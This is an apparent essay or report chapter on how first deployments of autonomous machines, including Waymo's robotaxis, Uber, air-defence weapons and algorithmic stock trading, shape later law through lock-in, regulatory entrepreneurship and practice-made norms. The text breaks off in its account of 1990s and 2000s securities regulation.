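# How first deployments set precedents for acceptable machine autonomy

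## First deployments and the ways law can respond to them

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company, from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, after similar incidents in May, and the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo kept its permit with only a freeway restriction added, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

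Machines now trade shares, fly, drive, diagnose illness, hold conversations and do office work without a person deciding every step. A first deployment is the first use of a system at a given level of autonomy with real users or real consequences, as opposed to a laboratory test. Regulators, courts, competitors and customers may then use it as a reference point for the next one. Authorities sometimes permit a deployment in advance and sometimes accept it after a company has gone ahead. The order affects who has to justify the practice and how easily anyone can undo it.

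One product can have several first deployments. A car with a safety driver, the same car with nobody in it, and the same empty car on a freeway each raise a new question for the public. California law uses the word "deployment" more narrowly. The deployment permits that the California DMV (2021) issued to Waymo and its competitor Cruise allowed the two companies to sell rides outside a testing program. Their earlier permits had covered testing on public roads, with limits on what they could charge. By the definition used here, the first deployment had already taken place during testing, because a test car on a public road can hit a pedestrian.

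### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving each action. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three degrees. A person may approve each act before the machine carries it out (human in the loop), a person may supervise and step in when needed (human on the loop), or the machine may act with no person involved (human out of the loop). Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used these names, which are now common. They have since spread well beyond weapons, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites technology companies and legal scholars who use them.

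*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. It cites the SAE levels of driving automation, an engineering standard, as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. For AI agents, software that takes actions on a user's behalf, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

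Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised. On this view, autonomy is a design decision that someone can be asked to defend, because it does not rise automatically as the technology improves.

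The hard cases lie between supervision and no human involvement. A supervisor with half a second to object can do little supervising, so Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the oversight was too limited to matter. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted by DefenseScoop, instead treats a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Requiring a person to approve each act can be just as ineffective. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to arms talks on the operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes, and who exercises little if any judgment.

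Firlej and Taeihagh add that a single machine can have different degrees of autonomy in different functions. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors but does not move, navigate or fire by itself. A precision-guided munition steers itself to a target that a person chose and triggers itself. So "the first autonomous weapon" or "the first autonomous car" is a poor description unless it specifies which decision the machine took over.

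### Formal and practical precedent

A precedent is an earlier decision or practice that later decisions follow, and in the formal sense the law requires them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes the strong version in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where a court must follow a higher court's earlier ruling even if it thinks the ruling was wrong, unless it has the power to overrule it.

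The duty holds only where the two cases are the same in all relevant respects, and lawyers can argue about which respects are relevant. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. That ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A later court may also distinguish the earlier case, which means pointing to a new fact and ruling more narrowly. Similarly, a judgment that a driverless shuttle may lawfully circle a university campus would not by itself settle whether the ruling covers campus shuttles, slow vehicles or automated driving in general.

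In the practical sense of precedent, people treat the earlier practice as normal even though no law compels them to. According to the encyclopedia, individuals feel free to reconsider what they decided last time, while institutions often treat past decisions as a constraint whether or not they still think them correct. Individuals also feel bound when somebody has relied on what they did before. Reliance matters a good deal for machines in public use, since a company may have bought a fleet and its customers may have arranged their lives around it. Theories of lock-in are attempts to explain how this reliance builds up.

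Agencies treat precedent in a way that falls between the two senses. The rules of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, list factors for deciding whether it may skip public comment on a request for an exemption. They include whether granting the request "would set a precedent" and whether the agency has granted identical relief before. This suggests that the first request of its kind should be opened to public comment, while later requests for the same relief may not need to be. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, a rejected applicant can ask the agency to reconsider on the ground that it misread a "law, regulation, or precedent". Later applicants can therefore use an early exemption to support their case.

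### Five legal starting positions

What a first deployment can become depends partly on where the deployer stood in law on the day before.

The law may prohibit the use, sometimes without legislators intending it. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) describes state laws that protected car dealers from pressure by manufacturers. Decades later, those laws hindered Tesla's direct sales to customers, and in several states its showroom staff were not allowed to quote a price.

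The law may prohibit a use in general but allow it case by case through exemptions, also called waivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for American vehicles, can let a manufacturer build vehicles that do not meet some of them. An exemption lasts two or three years, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to its *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*. One of the four statutory grounds for an exemption is that it would make development or field evaluation easier, so Congress accepted limited use on real roads as a way to gather evidence.

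Under a permit system, nobody may operate without permission, but the conditions are public and any applicant can try to meet them. California's 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles require companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the distance for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

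A fourth possibility is that the maker certifies its own product, as American car safety law has long required. NHTSA (2020) restated that the manufacturer must certify that a vehicle complies with the federal standards, and that the agency runs its own compliance tests. No official has to approve the design before the first sale.

Finally, existing law may have no rule that addresses the use. In *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2014) started from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, and concluded that computers could probably already drive cars lawfully on American roads. In an earlier post with the same title, Smith (2013) wrote that an invention "is not illegal simply because it is new", objecting to newspapers that called driverless cars illegal in all fifty states.

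These positions matter most when officials do nothing. If the law prohibits a use, or requires an exemption or a permit, a slow or undecided regulator keeps the machine off the market, but if the maker certifies its own product, or no rule applies, the same delay lets the machine spread. In the second situation, a company can start without persuading anybody, and officials may face thousands of users by the time they take an interest.

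Companies will therefore argue about which position they are in. Uber claimed that it was not a taxi company and so was not subject to taxi rules. Biber and colleagues call this an End-run, and distinguish it from a Gap, where no existing law applies. The two can be hard to tell apart at the time. In Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith said that the legality of automated driving came down to "interpretation or enforcement discretion", so a state that liked the technology could find that its laws already allowed it, and a hostile state could find that they didn't. A deployer may also be in two positions at once. A robotaxi company in California certifies the car under federal law, or seeks an exemption for it, and also needs a state permit to run it without a driver.

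### Four outcomes

Each case of early deployment can then end in one of four ways, or pass through several of them:

- Ratified as it stood. A later rule, permit or ruling makes the existing practice lawful, and the deployer changes nothing of importance.
- Ratified with conditions. The authorities accept the practice but attach limits to it, such as a licence, a speed cap or a duty to report accidents.
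- Cut back or withdrawn. The system loses all or part of its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which it may act by itself. Where an authority had granted permission and takes it back, this is a rollback.
- Permission granted first. The authorities allowed the use before it began, so there was nothing to ratify.

Biber and colleagues instead sort the regulator's choices into four types. A regulator can block the newcomer (Block), exempt it from the existing rules (Free Pass), apply those rules to it (OldReg) or write new ones (NewReg). Their scheme describes the content of the response well, but it doesn't distinguish new rules written before the product arrived from those written five years after. Free Pass also covers a regulator who does nothing, but inaction does not ratify a practice. Where no authority has acted, the practice may be common and even popular,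 but its legal status is still open.

The Waymo order shows that one case can have two outcomes. The state first issued permits, then in 2026 rolled back one part of the operating domain.

### When a deployment caused the rule

If a company puts a machine on the streets in March and the legislature legalizes it in October, the dates alone don't show that the launch led to the law. The launch may have pressured the legislature into acting. Or the bill may have been in draft before March, and the company may have launched because it had read the draft. Something else, such as a fall in the price of sensors, may also have led to both.

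The ride-hailing companies are the best-known example of the difficulty. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, argues that platforms such as Uber did well precisely where regulations protected incumbents from competition. If so, bad taxi rules explain why Uber grew, and they may also explain why politicians were ready to change the rules. Uber could then have been as much a symptom of the bad rules as a cause of their reform. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, a study of Uber's politics in the United States, describes a more direct link between the company and the change in rules. Uber successfully disregarded the existing rules, and the fight over how to regulate it then produced a second set of rules beside the old ones, largely on Uber's terms. The company often mobilized large numbers of its customers and drivers to lobby for it, which it could not have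 done with only an application on paper. This does not prove that taxi reform would have failed without Uber.

Four kinds of evidence can make the causal claim stronger than the dates alone.

If the text of a rule justifies a new limit by citing the miles, trades or diagnoses that a system had already completed, the deployment influenced the decision. California's mileage requirement also makes permission depend on operation, but the regulator set the test in advance and companies had to pass it. This is staged expansion, in which each wider permission depends on evidence from the previous step. An agency that has to rely on figures a company collected for its own purposes is in a weaker position.

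Another sign is a threshold that matches an existing product. For example, a weight limit just above the weight of the leading drone would suggest that the drafters had that drone in mind. But one has to check which came first, because manufacturers also design products to fit limits they expect.

An exemption for systems already in use is more telling. When a legislature applies a new requirement only to future products, it has usually judged that changing existing ones would be too expensive or lose too many votes. The exemption is therefore good evidence that deployment shaped the rule's scope, but weaker evidence of why the rule was made.

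The last is a failed reversal, in which an authority orders a system off the market, or announces that it will, and then retreats because too many people depend on it. This is the closest to a direct test of a fait accompli, a deployment so established that a regulator finds it hard to reverse. The reasons for the retreat need to be on record, since a reversal can also fail because the regulator loses in court on a technical point. A successful reversal is evidence against a fait accompli. Waymo was already operating in 15 cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), when California removed it from the state's freeways, so freeway driving had not become a fait accompli there. The case doesn't show whether city driving had, because the state did not try to stop it.

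Comparing places also helps. If a neighboring state with no deployment adopted the same rule in the same year, the deployment probably had little effect on the rule.

### Survivorship bias

All of this evidence comes from deployments that people remember, which are mostly the ones that lasted. Biber and colleagues ask how many innovations failed because of legal obstacles, and name a few. Napster let people share music files and lost to copyright law. ReDigi, a later digital music venture, met similar trouble. Aereo streamed broadcast television until the networks beat it in the Supreme Court in 2014, and it filed for bankruptcy the same year. Like Uber, each company deployed first and hoped the law would accommodate it. A history that includes Uber but omits these companies will make deploying first look like a reliable method.

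Business scholars have had this argument over Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. Critics, including the historian Jill Lepore, accused him of handpicking successes and ignoring promising technologies that failed.

Even the known failures are a skewed sample. Aereo is easy to find because its case reached the Supreme Court. There is little public record of a company that closed its pilot a week after receiving a warning letter, and none of one that stayed out of the market because its lawyers advised against launching. Automated trading, drones, self-driving cars, medical AI, chatbots and AI agents are all fields where machines reached real use, so counting outcomes across them cannot give the odds a company faces when it deploys first. The cases can still show how acceptance came about where it did, and the withdrawals among them deserve more attention than their small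 number suggests.

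## Why early use can shape later rules: explanations since 1980

California withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways with a single order, while Uber's ride-hailing survived many attempts to ban it. Since 1980, scholars have tried to explain why some technologies are harder to pull back than others. Their explanations variously emphasize what officials can know at the start, what earlier buyers chose, how loudly users complain, and what professionals come to regard as normal.

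### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing. While a technology is new, officials could change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

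A technology becomes harder to control because people build their plans around it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review restatement of the dilemma, the technology attracts groups that have an interest in keeping it, and they obstruct later control. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong.

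Collingridge thought some technologies were harder to change than others once in use. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. By these measures software is low-risk, since its developer can change it overnight. But people can come to depend on a program as much as on a power station, and his signs are less suited to detecting habits than inflexible equipment.

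Forecasts can add to entrenchment. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build large power stations in case it does. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks correct. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Genus and Stirling explain that competition can have a similar effect, because when firms or countries all race to perfect the same design, nobody explores the alternatives.

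His remedy was to make decisions that people could correct cheaply, rather than to forecast better. This meant keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs where the cost of control was unknown, and continuing to look for errors after a technology was established. He thought society should avoid decisions that it cannot take in small steps. The drawback is that many small units lose the economies of scale that a few large ones would bring.

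Collingridge was vaguer about who should make corrections. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not say how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could influence a decision against more powerful interests. He did distrust experts as a safeguard. In the 1930s a single scientist, the leading authority on lead in the environment, produced the findings behind an official safe exposure limit that was wrong.

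### Lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur offered a model to explain why one technology becomes entrenched while a rival of equal merit disappears, which the dilemma does not explain. Most readers know the model from a 1989 article in the *Economic Journal*. In the first version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two new technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Each buyer picks one technology and keeps it. Half the buyers, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B.

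Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because makers improve it and users learn how to get more out of it. Economists call this increasing returns. If nA and nB are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology, the next buyer's payoffs are:

| Next buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

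The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are what each type would get from a technology that nobody else used, so aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The terms r and s are what each earlier buyer adds to that amount.

An S-type abandons its natural preference when A pays more, that is, when aS + s·nA is greater than bS + s·nB. Rearranging gives the lead that A needs:

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

R-types preferred A from the start, so beyond this lead everyone chooses A, and each choice lengthens the lead. By the same reasoning, everyone chooses B once nB − nA exceeds (aR − bR) / r. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later mathematical treatment, describes these two leads as absorbing barriers, meaning that once the market reaches one, it never returns.

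Suppose delivery firms are choosing between robots that act alone and robots that a remote operator supervises. In this invented example, bold firms value unsupervised robots at 10 and supervised ones at 5, while cautious firms value unsupervised robots at 4 and supervised ones at 13. Each earlier buyer adds 2 to the value of the type it chose. A cautious firm will therefore switch to unsupervised robots once they lead by five buyers, since the lead must exceed 9/2. A bold firm will switch to supervised robots once they lead by three, since that lead must exceed 5/2.

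Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running score of coin tosses. Starting from zero, the chance of A reaching a lead of five before B reaches a lead of three is 3 in 8. Before any gains from popularity, the firms value supervised robots at 9 on average and unsupervised ones at 7, so in three cases out of eight the market settles on the option that suits them less well.

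Suppose that a city lets three firms run unsupervised robots as a pilot before anybody else may buy. Unsupervised robots then start with a lead of three, and their chance of taking the whole market doubles to 6 in 8, even though the robots and the firms' preferences are the same as before. The pilot also makes reversal more expensive later. When unsupervised robots are five ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would bring the next cautious firm back to supervised ones. With a lead of 20, it would take more than 31 for a cautious firm and more than 45 for a bold one.

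Arthur drew four conclusions about markets of this kind. They may settle on the inferior option even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Small taxes or subsidies cannot shift them once they have settled. Nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand alone, and minor accidents early on can decide the result. A government would also struggle to keep both options on the market, since a small subsidy does nothing and a large one may drive out the leader.

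These results depend on increasing returns. If each extra buyer makes a technology less attractive, as when dam builders run out of good sites, the two options in the model end up sharing the market equally. They may also share it if the gains from popularity level off early enough. Buyers in the model cannot delay their choice, and no company sets prices strategically, so real markets may lock in more or less easily than in the model.

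The historical evidence is disputed. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to keep the type bars from jamming. Remington mass-produced it, employers bought it, typists learned it, and the layout remained in use after the mechanical problem was gone. But Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-in Movement*, recall that they had challenged the empirical support for such stories, including that of the keyboard. The economic historian Paul David, who had made the keyboard famous, replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence and market failure can each occur without the other. The dispute is mostly over whether the winning option was inferior. The study of precedents requires only the weaker claim that an early lead could decide between two acceptable options.

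The model also has no regulator, so applying it to law takes an extra step. Users of the leading technology may become a constituency that makes a ban politically difficult. Or the rule itself may become more attractive as more states adopt it. Once ten states have copied a statute, the eleventh gets a tested text and an industry that already complies with it. In the second case, a legal precedent could lock in even if the technology does not.

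According to Arthur's own web page, *W. Brian Arthur*, Silicon Valley had embraced the idea of increasing returns by the 1990s, and Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, credited Arthur's ideas with the launch of the Java programming language. If an early lead is worth so much, it makes sense for companies to lose money to get one, and perhaps to take legal risks as well.

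### Growing "too big to ban"

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the American law professors Pollman and Barry (2017) name the legal version of this strategy and define it as running a business whose plan depends in significant part on changing the law. Most companies lobby to protect a business that is already lawful, but a regulatory entrepreneur starts one that may not be and needs the law to change in its favor before the money runs out.

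An earlier draft, Barry and Pollman (2016), describes the method in detail, with Uber's ride-hailing as the main example. Uber's drivers were people, so the case concerns how a service wins acceptance rather than machine autonomy, although Uber later tried the same approach with self-driving cars.

The company begins in a legal grey area, or creates one. Taxi rules, read literally, might cover the service, but the company can argue that officials didn't have such a service in mind when they wrote them. In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop. In Paris it paid its drivers' fines. According to Barry and Pollman, whether the company is right about the law is secondary at this stage, because it aims to keep operating until the law changes. They add that a credible promise not to enforce the old rule would help the company as much as a new statute.

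The next step is to grow faster than the regulator can respond. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. Losing money on each trip could be a reasonable investment if it attracted passengers who would object to a ban. In four years Uber added almost 12,000 cars to New York's streets, whereas the city had taken seventy-five years to raise the number of taxi medallions from about 12,000 to 13,000.

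Then the company calls on those passengers. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating in the state, Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with the drivers, and several weeks later officials granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

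The best evidence of a fait accompli would be a failed attempt at reversal, and this episode comes close. The emails and the lobbyists arrived together, so it is unclear which kind of pressure worked. The resulting permit was also temporary, so the state could still impose conditions.

New York is a more ambiguous case. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of Uber's fleet. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait and led to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan. But in 2018, although Uber was too big to ban, the city council capped new licences for ride-hailing cars.

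For the strategy to work, Barry and Pollman say, a business has to be able to add users quickly and cheaply, which suits software and rules out anything that needs slow construction or individual service. It also needs frequent contact with its users and some knowledge of where they live, so that it can direct their complaints to the right politician. It helps if the users include both wealthy people, whose opinions have the most influence on American policy, and people with modest incomes and sympathetic stories. Uber's advertisements in New York featured drivers who had struggled to pay their mortgages.

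The law matters as much as the business. A company can treat a fine as a cost, but executives are less willing to risk prison, and the threat of felony charges made mobile-payment firms more careful about licensing. State and local rules are easier targets than national ones because political campaigns cost less there, and a company can choose which governments to challenge and operate in the areas around a city that resists. When Portland, Oregon, refused to admit Uber, the company opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and in the suburbs, then pressured the city.

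Public support helps companies less in court, especially in federal court, where judges do not face elections. Popularity did not help Napster or Aereo there. However, the makers of video recorders won in the Supreme Court, and Federal Express got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977 after a year of hard lobbying. But Federal Express's largest competitor had changed sides, and the head of the regulator was an ally. Barry and Pollman take this as a sign that a national victory needs a lot of luck.

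These explanations do not imply that the winners deserved to win. Popular support is poor evidence for a new rule if the harm falls on people outside the jurisdiction, or if users do not understand what they are giving up. Both conditions could matter for autonomous machines. For example, passengers may like a car that frightens nearby pedestrians.

### Misfit and public opinion

Biber and colleagues, whose types of evasion and response appeared earlier, place companies like Uber in a longer history that includes the telephone, franchising and big-box stores. They argue that rules have to assume some form of business, because officials must decide whom to license, inspect and fine. A fire inspector can arrange a visit with the manager of a 500-room hotel, but an inspection requirement works badly for a homeowner with a day job who rents out a spare room ten nights a year. They use the term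 policy disruption for cases where a new way of doing business doesn't fit the form the rules assume. This can happen even if nobody set out to avoid the rules, which an account based on Uber can obscure.

One of their categories, the Solution, covers cases in which a new business removes the problem that a law was meant to address, but the law may still restrict it. This category has little to do with loopholes. The obvious parallel for an autonomous machine is a rule that presumes a human operator. A requirement that a driver be rested and sober is pointless if there is no driver, but deleting it does not settle what should have to be proven about the machine instead.

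Biber and colleagues advise regulators to start from neutrality between old and new kinds of business, then ask whether some public interest outweighs it, and finally consider people who relied on the old arrangement. This third step complicates the usual picture of a fait accompli, because both sides in the taxi dispute had investments to protect. Taxi owners had bought their medallions relying on the old rules.

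In *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), Kang takes a more favorable view. Taxi and hotel rules had protected established companies for decades, and few voters thought about them. By operating without permission, Uber and Airbnb forced governments to decide whether the old rules were worth keeping, when the public could judge the alternative from experience. Kang compares the result to a referendum. In this view, early use shapes later law by leading people to form opinions about rules they had rarely considered.

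The companies can lose such a referendum. Kang's example is electric scooter companies, which failed to win over the public as Uber and Lyft had. He also limits the argument to regulation by elected governments. A competitor or an injured customer with the right to sue has no reason to care how popular the defendant is.

One weakness in the comparison is that a referendum gives everyone one vote, while a company that mobilizes users through its own app chooses who hears about the issue and how. It may not contact the people who bear the risks. Kang also acknowledges the criticism that such campaigns can be deceptive. Still, the point about information is a good one, since legislators who have watched a service operate know more than those who have only read about it.

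### Norms made by military practice

The weapons that armed forces use can influence what later rules permit, according to the political scientist Ingvild Bode and her co-authors. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations*, Bode and Hendrik Huelss (2018) argued that standards of acceptable conduct emerge from the way people design weapons, train with them and use them, as well as from treaties and public debate. If soldiers routinely leave a certain decision to a machine, this can come to seem appropriate before any diplomat has discussed it.

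Bode and Tom Watts (2021) applied the idea to air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control*. For decades, navies and armies have used weapons that detect, track and fire at incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy put on its ships from 1980, can do all three by itself. Bode and Watts found that operators of such systems often had little time, limited information about the situation and a poor understanding of how the system had produced its output. They argue that governments got used to this diminished role and began to count it as human control.

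The danger became clear during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had very little time to decide whether to trust that classification. The Patriot stayed in service, which fits the idea that the practice had become normal, though an army with no substitute might have kept the weapon anyway.

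A better test is the first American policy on autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. It required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. It exempted several categories, including supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that the weapons do not select people as targets.

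This describes the Phalanx and its relatives quite exactly. The directive did not name them, but they had already been in service for some thirty years when it was written, so the match is fairly strong evidence that they influenced the drafters. The general rule was also worded in a way that left room for them. Firlej and Taeihagh note that the directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control", which American officials considered too restrictive because it might imply constant human input.

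Another explanation is that the category makes sense regardless of precedent. A crew has only seconds to respond to a missile, the target is an object, and the weapon protects a small area. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks to a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) cites a close-in weapon of this type as an example of high reliability within a narrow range of lawful behavior. Drafters who had never seen a Phalanx might have written a similar exemption. The directive also shows the limits of the precedent, because the Pentagon did not extend the exemption to autonomous attack even after three decades of automated defense.

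In 2023, however, a revision extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The original reason for the exemption, protecting people from an attack they could not stop in time, no longer applied in the same way, since there might be nobody aboard. This revision supports Bode's argument better than the 2012 text does.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Bode's account implies that the text will either exempt air-defence weapons already in service or define human control loosely enough for them to meet the definition.

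### Should regulators wait?

Adam Thierer defended early, unsupervised use, which these accounts can make look like a problem to solve. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), published by the Mercatus Center, he argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thought courts, competitors, consumer-protection agencies and ordinary social adjustment could deal with problems as they appeared. In his view, a policy built on worst-case scenarios will guard against many harms that would never have happened and block benefits that nobody will be able to count.

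Thierer and Collingridge agree that officials know little at the start, but they disagree about what happens later. Thierer's position depends on correction still being possible after a technology has spread, which Collingridge and Arthur give reasons to doubt. It is also weaker where a single early failure could kill someone, because damages paid afterwards do not undo a death. Thierer allowed for restrictions where a harm was grave and hard to reverse, so much of the practical argument is about which technologies pose such harms.

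But laws can also become entrenched. In New York, for example, officials limited the number of taxis, which made taxi medallions valuable and gave their owners a strong reason to defend the limit. A strict rule written in a technology's first year, when little is known about it, may gain defenders in the same way. The concern about irreversible deployments therefore applies to prohibitions as well.

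Nathan Cortez, a law professor, tried to escape this choice in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014). Many scholars had advised agencies facing a new technology to wait, or to rely on informal guidance and warnings until they knew more. Cortez thought this caution could backfire, because an agency's tentative first position tends to become fixed and may then change only after a disaster. His main example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which drafted a policy on medical software in the late 1980s, never completed it, and went on using informal guidance as the software became far more powerful.

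His alternative was for an agency to issue binding rules early and limit the risk of error by having each rule expire on a fixed date unless renewed, or by committing to review it by a deadline. The agency can then act on what it already knows, and officials have to reconsider the rule when there is more evidence. In Collingridge's terms, an expiry date lowers the control cost of the rule.

An expiry date also means that a rule lapses if officials do nothing, whereas an ordinary rule stays in force. This protects innovators from obsolete restrictions, but it may help a company that has gained millions of users while the restriction was in force, because the company only has to block its renewal. If the expiring rule is a permission, the company has to win renewal to keep it.

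### Predictions for the cases

A single case may fit several of these explanations, so they are easier to tell apart by the results that would count against each one.

| Explanation | What the cases should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma of control | Few limits at launch, and later limits that cost more as investment and dependence grow | Regulators who foresaw the main harms, or who withdrew a widely used system cheaply |
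| Lock-in | Once one degree of autonomy has a clear lead, even cautious buyers choose it | Supervised and unsupervised systems that share a market for years despite increasing returns |
| Regulatory entrepreneurship | Success for companies with many users facing local officials and modest fines | Success without users, or against a determined national regulator |
| Policy disruption | Conflict wherever a rule presumes a human operator, whether or not anyone planned it | New systems that fit the old rules without difficulty |
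| Lawbreaking as referendum | Later rules that follow public opinion, including against the company | Unpopular systems that win lasting permission |
| Practice-made norms | Later rules that describe or exempt what is already in service | Rules that force established systems to change |
| Permissionless innovation | Prompt correction of harms through lawsuits, competition and existing law | Known harms that persist because users depend on the system |
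| Timed rules | Early rules that officials revise on schedule, and informal guidance that lingers | Expiry dates that officials extend without looking at the evidence |

In the United States, national agencies oversee aircraft, securities trading and medical devices, while states and cities have much of the power over how cars operate on their roads. If Pollman and Barry are right, companies that deployed first should have done better on the roads than in the air or in hospitals. Lock-in and practice-made norms give no reason to expect that difference, because they depend on how widely people use a system, not on who regulates it.

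## Automated trading: growth first, limits after crashes, 1980s to 2026

Computers were buying and selling shares in the American securities markets, with no person deciding on each order, well before federal rules dealt with the practice. If Pollman and Barry are right, these markets should have been a hard place for a first deployment.

### A robot at the keyboard

Nasdaq, an early electronic stock market, gave traders a terminal for typing in their orders. In 1987, the trader Thomas Peterffy's engineers wired his terminal to a computer that traded by algorithm, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012). A senior Nasdaq official who came to see it told Peterffy that he was breaking the rules, because all orders had to go through the keyboard. In an interview broadcast by Public Radio Tulsa (2015), Peterffy recalled that he had one week to fix the violation.

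His engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the orders, which satisfied the rule. On busy days it typed so fast that it sounded like a machine gun.

The keyboard rule is a small example of what Biber and colleagues call policy disruption. Its drafters presumably assumed that a person would be typing, but the rule only covered how an order entered the terminal, not who decided on it. The robot therefore complied with the rule while leaving people out of the decision as completely as the cable had. Nasdaq could have responded by requiring a human trader. The story comes mainly from Peterffy himself, and one firm's robot did not bind anyone else, so it is better used to illustrate how such a practice gets accepted than to prove that it was the turning point.

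### A legal place for electronic markets

In the 1990s companies set up private electronic venues, known as alternative trading systems, that matched buyers with sellers by computer. These venues did not decide what to buy or sell, but they took orders as data, so a program could trade on them directly, without rubber fingers to type its orders.

When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules for alternative trading systems in December 1998, these systems handled more than 20% of orders in Nasdaq securities and almost 4% of orders in exchange-listed shares. The SEC's *Regulation of Exchanges and Alternative Trading Systems* gives these figures as part of the reason for the rules. The law had treated the systems as brokers, under a framework more than sixty years old. They had no duty to admit investors fairly or to have enough computing capacity for busy days, and some had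 failed on them. On Instinet, the best-known system, professional dealers could quote each other better prices than they showed the public.

The new rules, called Regulation ATS, let a venue choose between registering as an exchange and remaining a broker with extra duties that depended on its share of trading. A venue with less than 5% had to notify the SEC, keep records, file quarterly reports and avoid calling itself an exchange. At 5% of the volume in a security, it also had to show its best prices to the public through a registered market. At 20%, it also had to admit customers on objective criteria and make sure its systems could handle the load.

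This was ratification with conditions rather than staged expansion, because venues did not have to prove anything before they grew. The SEC's use of market-share figures is good evidence that their growth influenced its decision. The SEC (1998) also let the established exchanges run pilot trading systems for up to two years without prior approval, because needing approval for every rule change had made it hard for them to compete.

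Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, went further and gave fast electronic markets an advantage. Its Rule 611 prohibits "trade-throughs", in which a market executes an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. The rule protects a displayed price only if it is automated, meaning an incoming order can trade against it immediately without a person involved. Other markets can therefore ignore a better price at a market that relies on people to handle orders.

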